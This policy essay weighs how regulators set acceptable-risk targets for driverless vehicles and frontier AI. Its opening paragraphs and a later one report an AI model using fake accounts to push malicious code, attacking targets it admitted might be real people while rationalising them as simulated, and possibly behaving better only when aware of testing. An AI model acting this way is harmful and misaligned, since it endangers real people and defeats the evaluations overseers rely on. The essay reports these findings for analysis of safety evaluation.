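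The best independent check so far concerns a separate incident with the same model in July 2026, during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's experiments with simulated versions of that test. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. These results support the central finding of the September assessment, and they come from researchers with no product to defend. The researchers also found similar behaviour in other companies' models, so one company's training choices are less likely to be the whole explanation.

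XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or the models may be more aware that they are being tested. If awareness of testing explains the improvement, the problem would only appear to be fixed.

### When a good story is enough

Public pressure favours a good story when people judge an explanation soon after a failure and have no means of testing it. Suppose a plausible story and a real investigation would win back the same customers this month, but the investigation costs $9 million more and cuts the chance of a repeat from 50% to 10%. It pays for itself only if a repeat would cost the company more than

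9 ÷ 0.4 = $22.5 million.

A company with few vehicles, or one that expects to be sold within the year, may not expect to bear a loss of that size. A company with a large fleet and a permit it could lose is better off doing a real investigation, if people notice when the failure happens again and connect it with the earlier explanation.

Somebody who waits for results exerts a different kind of pressure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, wants proof that Waymo has solved its cars' problems before lifting the freeway ban. A story about what went wrong won't meet that demand, but a working fix will, and the company could reach one by retraining the software until it passes, without ever learning why it failed.

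Interpretability becomes worthwhile when such tests are not enough. Some failures are so rare that nobody could drive far enough to confirm a fix without knowing what triggers them. In other cases, the machine may behave better because it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind can't show whether it does. The disagreement about Anthropic's newer models is one such case, and the tools that might resolve it provide only weak evidence for now.

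Outsiders can check whether a company has found the real cause of a failure by asking it for predictions, even if they can't see inside the machine. If engineers say that a self-driving bus failed to detect a pedestrian because of her umbrella, they should be able to say which other objects will confuse it and which won't. Someone outside the company can then test those predictions on a track, using an umbrella, a parasol and a large kite.

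## Whether a risk target should follow public aversion

If people want a driverless car to be four or five times as safe as a human driver, a regulator can write that number into the rules, ignore it, or ask which of the reasons behind it are good. Scholars of risk argued about this choice long before driverless cars. Some think the public aversion behind such demands is mostly an error, and that regulators who give in to it let people die. Others think it expresses values, such as consent, control and accountability, that a count of expected deaths leaves out. The aversion may also be partly sound reasoning, because a failure nobody can explain is evidence about how safe a machine is.

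### Aversion as an error that costs lives

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, argued for keeping public fear out of regulation. He wrote that anxious voters, a Congress that responds to them and agencies working with uncertain science push one another towards spending huge sums on tiny risks. In one case he had heard as an appeals judge, a company disputed the last $9.3 million of the cost of cleaning up a waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. The extra work would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp and no children played there. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, to redirect such money to where it would save more lives.

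In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the law professor Cass Sunstein described a mechanism that could produce such spending. When people feel a strong emotion, he argued, they concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. In one experiment he cites, people said what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a short, painful electric shock. The median payment to avoid the loss was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, while the median payment to avoid the shock was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%.

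Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Students who faced a tenfold higher risk offered on average 173% more than those who faced the lower risk when he described the cancer plainly, and 81% more when he described it in gruesome detail. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant, so the shock experiment is the better evidence.

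If probability neglect explained the demand for very safe machines, people should respond less to the death rate for self-driving cars than for human-driven ones. The Chinese survey by Liu, Yang and Xu allows a rough check. On their fitted curves, halving the death rate raised the share of respondents who accepted the risk by 5.5 percentage points for human-driven cars and 5.0 for self-driving cars. Respondents were rather insensitive to the rate in both cases, and barely more so for self-driving cars. Neglect may help to explain why people's demands are so strict in general, but it doesn't explain why they are stricter for machines. Neglect could matter more just after a widely reported death, which the survey did not simulate.

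In his footnotes, Sunstein concedes that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard. He also distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't, and concedes that under uncertainty people might do well to focus on the worst case. A driverless bus that has hit a pedestrian for unknown reasons falls between risk and uncertainty. Its record gives a collision rate, but nobody can be sure the rate will stay the same on a new route or in winter.

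### What waiting would cost

In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a policy research organization, estimated how many lives could be lost through excessive caution about automated cars. They compared letting consumers use the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. These levels correspond to safety factors of about 1.1, 4 and 10, so the 75% policy is close to what people asked for in surveys.

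As Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, their model calculates yearly deaths with and without automated cars under assumptions the user enters. It doesn't predict the future. The user chooses how much people will drive, how the safety of ordinary cars will change, when automated cars will arrive and how fast they will spread. The user also chooses how safe the automated cars are at first, how quickly they improve and whether owners can upgrade them.

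Kalra and Groves examined 500 sets of assumptions and found that waiting for perfect autonomous vehicles did not save lives in the long run under any of them. At best, waiting led to about as many deaths as deploying the vehicles earlier, and at worst it led to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these scenarios for the United States.

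| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, when 10% safer than the average human driver | 2040, when nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

With early release, the cars become nearly perfect only five years sooner. Much of the gain must therefore come from the 20-year head start in sales, which puts many automated cars on the road by the time they are very safe.

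So the estimate depends heavily on people buying the cars. The user of the model has to assume a rate of adoption, and a bad crash doesn't change that rate unless the user thinks of it. Early release loses its advantage if mistrust reduces its benefit by more than

1 − 580,000 ÷ 1,100,000 ≈ 47%.

Suppose a crash might set off a backlash so severe that automated cars would save nobody before 2070. Early release would still save more lives on average if the chance of that backlash were below the same 47%, even on the generous assumption that waiting carries no such risk.

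Both researchers took this danger seriously. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes Groves as warning that an unprepared public might cause the technology to be "put on ice for 20 years". But a freeze that began in 2020 would end in 2040, when the cars in the waiting scenario first go on sale. Early release would do worse than waiting only if the freeze left the cars less safe or buyers more reluctant. Kalra thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, and says he had no influence on the work.

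Events since 2020 fit neither scenario. Waymo put a few thousand robotaxis on the road instead of selling cars to the public. In the insurance institute's study, they crashed 68% less often than human drivers, well beyond the 10% standard.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility of releasing cars that are slightly less safe than human drivers, if use on real roads would improve them fast enough to save more lives overall. Some people would die in the early years so that more could live later. A pedestrian could reasonably object that nobody asked for her consent, even if she understood the probabilities correctly.

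### Aversion as a judgement about values

Consent matters even when total deaths fall. Suppose that crashes in a city kill 30 car occupants and 10 pedestrians a year, and that automated cars would change these figures to 5 and 15. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrians, who get no ride in return, would face a 50% higher risk of death. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that a fall in total deaths may be unethical if one group becomes safer at another's expense. It adds that society may not accept a particularly frightening risk in exchange for a net gain in safety.

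Paul Slovic, whose dread factor includes lack of control and unfairly divided risks, and the law professor Dan Kahan defended public attitudes more broadly. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), they and their colleagues reviewed a later book in which Sunstein proposed delegating decisions about risk to experts whom politicians could not easily overrule. They argued that people judge dangers partly by their idea of a good society, which they call cultural cognition. For example, somebody who distrusts large companies may see a robotaxi's mistake as recklessness, while somebody who admires inventors may see it as a normal early problem with a new technology. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic added that experts have such worldviews too, and that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's perceptions as faulty reasoning.

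Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural cognition results from the limits of human reasoning, partly because people pick up their fears from those around them. If two neighbours' political loyalties lead them to different estimates of how often robotaxis crash, at least one of them is wrong about a fact, and a regulator would have no reason to compromise between their estimates.

Sunstein is right about beliefs of this kind, but some objections would remain even if everybody agreed on the crash rate. In one study he discusses, people reacted much more strongly to nuclear waste than to radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses, when the stated risk was the same. The gap was about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Sunstein treats this as evidence that emotion leads people to neglect probability, but the respondents may also have been reacting to the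 fact that somebody is responsible for nuclear waste but not for radon.

One way to separate values from errors is to see whether an objection survives accurate information and familiarity. In experiments by Tariq and colleagues, participants were much more willing to keep an algorithm after a mistake when algorithms were the conventional way to do the job. Convention alone doesn't add consent or accountability, so much of the reluctance to keep algorithms probably wasn't a settled objection to machines.

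In *Fear of Democracy*, the reviewers also say the best defence of Sunstein's proposal is that expert cost-benefit analysis may protect the law from a divisive contest over whose vision of society should prevail. They want procedures that are rational and respect different worldviews, but admit these are difficult to design. Starr would probably also have objected to Breyer's civil servants. According to Khlaaf and West, he thought a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risks, and that putting technical experts in charge of the decision was a sign of autocracy.

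A regulator can also respect a value without turning it into a safety factor. If people object that nobody is accountable for a driverless bus, making the bus five times safer would reduce collisions but would not make anyone accountable for those that still happen. A rule that names a responsible person would address the objection more directly.

### What one unexplained failure proves

Public aversion also has some support from statistics. Suppose a fleet of driverless buses has a failure rate of *r* serious injuries per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is about

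e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* ≈ 3.0.

After *n* miles without a failure, a regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3.0/*n*. The chance of at most one failure is

e^(−*rn*) × (1 + *rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* ≈ 4.7.

A single failure thus raises the upper bound to 4.7/*n*, which is about 1.6 times as high.

If the regulator requires 95% confidence that the buses cause no more than one serious injury per 2 million miles, 6 million miles without a serious injury are just enough. If one occurs in those 6 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is about one per 1.3 million miles, and the fleet fails. To pass, it would need roughly another 3.5 million miles without a serious injury, for a total of about 9.5 million.

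Now suppose that engineers find the cause and prove that they have removed it. They can argue that the injury belongs to a version of the bus that no longer exists, and that the repaired bus would have driven all 6 million miles without hurting anybody. If the regulator agrees to exclude the failure, the bound returns to 3.0/*n*. Without an explanation, the failure still counts. In this example, a proven explanation saves 3.5 million miles of testing, so it is reasonable to worry more about a failure that nobody can explain.

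But the argument holds only if the repair works, and a company can announce one that doesn't. Waymo released an update for stopped school buses, for example, but most of the known incidents came after it. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Until the regulator finds out what caused the later incidents, there is no reason to discount them.

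The repair must also not introduce a new fault. The hypothetical car that hit a parked fire engine did so because an earlier repair had stopped it from braking for bridges.

A further assumption is that miles driven before the repair still count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as support for a claim about reliability only if they used the same version of the software. A regulator who applied this literally would make the bus company drive another 6 million miles if it repaired the fault, but only 3.5 million if it didn't. The rule would therefore reward the company for not fixing its buses. A compromise is to give some credit for the earlier miles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes cautious statistical methods for doing this when there is reason to believe that a change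 was an improvement.

But too much credit can be dangerous. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recall that Boeing cited a subsystem's good record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed.

The formulas also assume that failures occur independently and that future miles will resemble past ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies the case where a failure in one test changes the chance of a failure in the next. For example, a bus stuck in a faulty state may keep failing until somebody restarts it, which the simple bound does not account for.

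Setting failures aside becomes harder to defend each time a company does it. A fleet with five injuries and five successful repairs would get the same bound of 3.0/*n* as a fleet with no injuries, but counting all five would give 10.5/*n*. Five separate faults are a reason to suspect a sixth. Waymo's June 2026 recall was its fourth in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026), and Waymo filed two more in November. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) examine how much further testing to demand after engineers remove a fault. Repeating the original test ignores what the failure revealed about the developer's ability to prevent faults.

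Finally, an accident may not have a single cause that engineers can remove. As Kroll and colleagues point out, a rubber seal that failed in the cold explains how the space shuttle Challenger exploded, but not why the launch went ahead when some people at NASA and its contractors knew of the danger. A better seal would not have fixed the problem that let the launch go ahead.

Even if every assumption holds, a factor of 1.6 is far smaller than the factor of four or five that people ask for. The factor also shrinks as failures accumulate. For a fleet that has had 63 crashes, one more raises the upper bound by little more than 1%, whether or not anyone can explain it. An unexplained failure is therefore a good statistical reason for extra caution when a fleet is new or the harm is rare and severe, but almost no reason when the failure is a minor crash in a large fleet with a long record.

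### When every vehicle has the same fault

An average rate also doesn't show how failures cluster. Suppose a city has 1,000 buses, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of a collision on any given day. If human drivers make errors independently, the city has one collision every ten days on average, and a day with five or more comes about once in 36,000 years. If the buses instead share a software fault that appears on one day in 10,000, all 1,000 collide on the same day about once every 27 years on average, with no collisions in between. The long-run average is the same, but the city's hospitals could treat one injured person every ten days, not 1,000 in a morning.

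Most shared faults are less extreme. If a fleet's buses are all confused by open umbrellas at dusk, each will fail only when it meets one, so the collisions will be spread over months. Shared software also makes repairs quicker and lets the whole fleet's miles count towards the same *n*, whereas one person's clean driving record is little evidence about the next driver. But a change that affects a whole city may trigger the same weakness in many vehicles at once, and miles driven before that change provide little warning.

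Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out the traffic signals in roughly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops, and some sent remote staff requests for confirmation before proceeding. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing, several at the same junctions.

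### The case against a double standard

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin uses the power cut to argue that people judge machines unfairly. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) notes that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash or an injury, yet the stalled cars made the local news. He contrasts this with the roughly 115 Americans who die on an average day in crashes with human drivers. The figure for 2025 was probably closer to 100 a day, based on the regulator's early estimate of 36,640 deaths for the year, which Defant (2026) cites in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. Slotkin also cites Waymo's own finding that its cars had 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers over more than 220 million miles. He argues that anything that slows the spread of such cars allows people to die.

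Slotkin's comparison of the harms is hard to answer, because nobody films the people who die when a safer technology arrives late. But the power cut doesn't support his case well. The cars stopped together because they followed the same cautious rule and depended on the same remote staff, while human drivers could each decide when to go. This caused congestion, and might have done more harm if ambulances had needed those junctions. Tsipursky (2026) makes the related point in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that a robotaxi's safety on an average road in normal conditions doesn't show what it will do in unusual ones. Slotkin's explanation of the double standard is doubtful too. He blames drivers' inflated opinion of themselves, but when Shariff and colleagues corrected that opinion, people's demands on self-driving cars did not detectably change.

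A more fundamental reply is that human driving is a poor standard. In *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Conner (2026) compares using this standard to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. He supports a rule from the campaign group Families for Safe Streets that would require automated cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never less safe than them in any operational design domain (a set of conditions engineers built the system for, such as city streets in clear weather). Conner points out that commercial flying is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile, and credits regulation that aims to prevent disasters.

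Expecting more of a machine because it can do more is not an objectionable double standard. The number of deaths caused by waiting depends on how much the machine still has to improve. Requiring cars to be ten times as safe as human drivers is the 90% policy that Kalra and Groves found would lead to many avoidable deaths, but waiting would lead to few if cars have nearly reached that standard. By Waymo's figures, its cars already exceed the standard for serious-injury crashes, where human drivers' rate is about 17 times as high, but not for all injury crashes, where it is 5.6 times as high.

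The condition on separate domains has better support, because a good average can hide a dangerous situation. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars drove past signs announcing closed ramps. Millions of safe miles on city streets would not have revealed this error. But checking each domain takes time. If human drivers cause a certain harm once every 2 million miles, a developer needs 6 million miles without that harm in every domain to show that its cars do no worse, and a fleet may take years to drive that far through roadworks at night.

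Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object that claims about the lives self-driving cars could save draw attention away from other ways of making roads safer. If lower speed limits prevented a third of road deaths, for example, fewer people would die because of a delay in self-driving cars. This weakens the argument that delay causes deaths, but only in places that adopt such measures.

### Whether machines owe more explanation than people

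People are unreliable at explaining their own decisions. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. A bus driver who blames low sun for a collision may be similarly mistaken.

In a 2019 article, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues used evidence of this kind to argue that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. In their view, a machine's decision needs the aims and reasons people give one another as justification, not an account of its internal workings. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagreed in a 2022 article, *Algorithmic and human decision making*, which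 defends a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

Zerilli's position is more persuasive for a rejected loan than for a crash. A loan applicant wants to know whether the bank's reasons were fair. The Cruise car dragged a woman because it was trying to get out of the traffic, but that explanation in terms of aims is not enough to prevent another such accident. Engineers also needed to know that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision.

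There are practical reasons to ask more of the developer than of a human driver. Investigators know from long experience how drivers fail, so they can often guess that one was tired or distracted even when his account is wrong. They have no such experience with a new machine. But its engineers can replay the log with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a driver, and whatever they discover applies to every vehicle with the same software.

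These reasons justify demanding a testable cause, but not demanding that a machine describe its own reasons, since such descriptions can be as unreliable as the shoppers' were. If investigators can't find the cause, the developer can still compensate with more failure-free miles, as the bus company could with 3.5 million.

### What each view would let into a target

Each view would admit different parts of the aversion into a risk target.

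| Part of the aversion | If it is mostly error | If it expresses values | If it is partly sound inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror at one vivid crash | No | Yes, if it reflects a lasting concern | Only as far as the crash changes the estimated risk |
| Unfamiliarity with the machine | No | Only if people still object once it is familiar | Yes, while its record is short |
| Pedestrians' lack of consent | Perhaps, as a rational value that experts overlook | Yes | No, because it isn't evidence about the risk |
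| Nobody to hold responsible | Perhaps, for the same reason | Yes, though a number can't satisfy it | Only if it makes the developer less careful |
| A failure with an unknown cause | Only if nobody can estimate the probability | Yes, if people believe they are owed an answer | Yes, by a factor of about 1.6 after one failure |
| One fault in every vehicle | Yes, if it adds to expected deaths | Yes, if people especially want to avoid disasters | Yes, because past miles may not predict the next failure |

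None of the three views supports copying a factor of four or five from the surveys. The respondents didn't say how much of that factor came from doubts about the evidence, how much from a wish for somebody to be accountable and how much from fear, and each calls for a different response. The case for a stricter number is strongest where a fleet is new, the possible harm is severe and the same fault could affect many vehicles at once. A separate limit on the risk to pedestrians is the more natural way to protect them, because a fall in passenger deaths then can't hide a rise in pedestrian deaths.

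## How regulators can set a target that takes aversion into account

Nuclear and aviation regulators had to decide how much weight to give public fear long before driverless buses existed. Both published numerical limits, with tighter limits for more severe accidents. They based the numbers on accident records and engineering judgement, not on surveys of how safe people want machines to be.

### Britain's tolerability bands

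In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, wrote that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed nuclear plants, to publish guidelines on the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

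HSE distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk if they will live with it to get a benefit, provided they trust that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk if they would take it more or less as it stands. "Acceptable risk" in the wider sense, meaning risk that a regulator permits, includes both. HSE uses two figures to divide risks to the public into three bands.

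| Yearly risk of death to any one member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Normally stop, because the risk is intolerable |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, given the cost |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Keep up the existing precautions |

HSE took these figures from risks that people already ran. The most dangerous jobs that large groups ordinarily accepted, such as working at a coal face, killed about 1 in 1,000 workers a year. HSE made that the limit for workers and set the limit for the public ten times lower, which happened to match the risk of dying in a traffic accident. For new nuclear stations, it adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000, partly because designers could achieve it.

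The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considered it normal that people may expect more protection from a hazard whose cause they don't understand well. But it kept the same upper limit on risk for every large industrial plant, rather than tightening the limit by a set factor to reflect that expectation. It left Parliament and the public to decide whether nuclear power was worth its risks.

HSE added a margin for what its engineers could not calculate, but not for the public's dread of radiation. In 1988 the engineers put the chance of an uncontrolled release of radioactivity from a modern reactor at about 1 in a million a year. This estimate left out human error and other factors that they could not then quantify, so HSE treated the true figure as somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

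The bands would need adjusting for road vehicles. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads, or roughly 1 in 40,000. If driverless cars exposed everybody to the upper limit of 1 in 10,000, they would kill about four times as many people as today's traffic does. A limit for a machine that replaces people therefore also has to take into account the risk when people do the same task.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

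In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite this limit as an example of what frontier AI lacks. Its origin is less grand than it sounds. Official guidance explains that airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which left a budget of one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

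10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Regulators allow less severe failures to happen more often. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely engineers calculate that failure to be. This protects passengers if the calculation is wrong.

Aviation and nuclear regulators do not trust such numbers for complicated software. Aviation engineers follow the DO-178 standard, which requires more rigorous development and testing for more critical software but does not assign the finished program a failure rate. HSE wrote in 1992 that the best anyone could justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system was one failure in 10,000 demands. British nuclear designers therefore had to back up such a system with a simpler one that used conventional hardware. If each system fails once in 10,000 demands, independently of the other, they fail together once in 100 million.

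A regulator could similarly ask for a driverless bus to have a separate emergency braking system, simple enough for engineers to check line by line, alongside the opaque network that drives. This would limit the harm from an inexplicable failure even if no one could explain it. But simple systems can make implausible errors too, like the hypothetical car that hit a fire engine because it had a written rule to ignore stationary objects.

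### Tighter limits for larger accidents

Regulators who want to be stricter about disasters often limit the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people:

F ≤ C ÷ Nᵃ.

C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly the limit tightens as accidents get larger. If C is one fatal accident every ten years, accidents that kill 100 or more people are permitted at most once every 1,000 years when *a* = 1 and once every 100,000 years when *a* = 2.

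An exponent of 1 is roughly neutral about the size of accidents, because it permits those that kill 10 to 100 people to cause about as many deaths in total as those that kill 1 to 10. An exponent of 2 permits the larger accidents to cause only about a tenth as many deaths as the smaller ones, so a regulator who uses it is treating a death in a large accident as worse than a death in a small one.

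The choice of *a* determines whether the hypothetical bus fleet passes, given that its shared fault injures 1,000 people in a single morning about once every 27 years. Human drivers in the same city injure one person every ten days, or 36.5 a year. Suppose the regulator counts injuries instead of deaths and sets C at 36.5. With *a* = 1, a morning with 1,000 injuries may happen 36.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0365 times a year, or once every 27 years, so the fleet just passes. With *a* = 2, it may happen only once in about 27,000 years, so the fleet fails.

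Dutch guidance for hazardous plants uses an exponent of 2 and permits accidents that kill 100 or more people no more than once in 10 million years. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has taken over HSE's nuclear work, proposes in its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), an upper limit of once in 100,000 years for such accidents. ONR's count of deaths also includes people who would die of cancer years later. Its limits for radiation doses to people off the site work much like an exponent of 1, because the permitted frequency of accidents falls to a tenth for each tenfold rise in dose.

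Exponents above 1 can lead to more deaths. Suppose a city can afford to repair only one of two faults in its buses. One kills a pedestrian every year. The other would kill 100 people about once in 200 years, which averages half a death a year. If the limit permits two fatal accidents a year and *a* is 2, the first fault is within the limit, but the second exceeds it 25 times over. The city has to repair the second fault and leave the first, which kills twice as many people on average. With *a* = 1, both faults would be within the limit, so the city could repair the first.

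A high exponent may not match what people fear, either. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that the number of deaths poorly predicts how society reacts, because people also treat an accident as a sign of what could happen next. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it badly damaged the American nuclear industry. An exponent on the number of deaths also adds no weight to an inexplicable failure that kills one pedestrian, because one raised to any power is still one.

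Disasters cause extra deaths by overwhelming hospitals, but a regulator can add those deaths to N directly. An exponent of 2 is also hard to use in practice, because it requires the most precise knowledge of frequency for the largest accidents, for which there is the least evidence.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a human standard instead of a number. The government must write its safety principles so that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make the roads safer. In June 2026 the Department for Transport published draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). It proposed requiring the vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent drivers, but no safer, because nobody had defined a higher standard and a stricter one could delay the benefits. The consultation closed on 9 September,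 according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

This is already a stricter standard than the average driver. The department decided against a numerical target for three main reasons:

- Developers could not collect enough data before large-scale deployment to show that their cars met it.
- Suitable benchmarks are hard to find, because safety varies between types of road and official statistics miss some collisions.
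- A crash rate becomes known only afterwards, whereas the minister has to authorize a vehicle beforehand.

The ten draft principles instead describe behaviour, and some deal with parts of the aversion that a crash rate leaves out. A car should behave predictably, in a way that other road users understand. It should respond safely to emergency services and obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks. It should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, which would protect pedestrians from being endangered to make passengers safer.

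On these principles, a regulator could act against a fleet that repeatedly entered closed lanes, even if its crash record were excellent. A behavioural standard therefore suits implausible errors better than an average does. But officials may punish a strange but harmless manoeuvre while overlooking an ordinary-looking one that injures more people.

The department left explainability out of the principles, saying other parts of the system could deal with it better. The Act lets the government demand data and provides for independent investigations, so a developer may still have to account for an accident after it happens.

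Six public workshops that the department commissioned in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk suggest that the standard will cause disagreements. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that participants often assumed a careful and competent driver would have avoided the accidents described to them. Few real drivers, however careful, would meet that expectation. Participants accepted the phrase "careful and competent" more readily once they understood that it meant better than average. They distrusted evidence directly from manufacturers and put most faith in independent certification and real-world results. Six workshops can't show how common these views are, but the distrust supports the idea that people demand extra safety partly as a margin for doubt.

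### Germany, Europe and the United States

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry decided that licensing automated vehicles is justified only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. It called this a positive balance of risks and said that, if vehicles achieve it, the unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep them off the road. The commission's rules are ethical guidance. Germany's 2021 law allowing driverless vehicles requires a system that avoids and reduces harm, but doesn't specify how much safer than human drivers the vehicles must be.

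The European Union has come closest to setting a numerical target. Its 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles gives an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident records for existing vehicles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that would be one death per 300 million miles. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

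A United Nations regulation on automated driving also uses the competent and careful driver as its general standard. If countries adopt it, the regulation should take effect in early 2027. It would require developers to present a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and to monitor their vehicles in service.

American federal law does not require anyone to approve a car's automated driving before it goes on the road. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights. The regulator can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and states decide who may run driverless services. As a result, American authorities often decide what they will accept only after something goes wrong, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

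None of these rules includes a factor like the four or five in the surveys.

### Why frontier AI developers use capabilities instead

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly define their limits by what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or stops, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

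Developers prefer targets based on capabilities because they can test capabilities before release, whereas the probability of a catastrophe depends on events with no precedent. Suppose the yearly risk is the number of people who would attempt an attack, multiplied by the chance that each gets past the safeguards and by the chance that the attack succeeds because of the model's help. If the top of the plausible range for each of these three factors is ten times the bottom, the product could be 1,000 times higher at the top of its range than at the bottom. As Raman and colleagues point out, such estimates may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

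The drawback of capability thresholds is that nobody knows how much harm they permit, because the same ability is more dangerous when many people want to misuse it or when safeguards are weak. Ziosi and colleagues add that it is harder to justify a safeguard or decide how strong it should be when the threshold isn't tied to a specific harm. Capability thresholds are also poorly suited to inexplicable failures. Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability, for example, was less worrying than the fact that it carried on despite signs that its targets were real.

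Current law leaves the level of acceptable risk largely to developers. California's frontier AI act requires the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve the model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, but the act sets no maximum probability. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code, under which they define risk tiers, explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and include a safety margin. For high-risk systems such as medical software, the Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, again without giving a figure.

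### When the baseline moves

Many frontier developers assess how much risk a new model adds rather than the total risk. The baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. European railways have long used a similar principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one.

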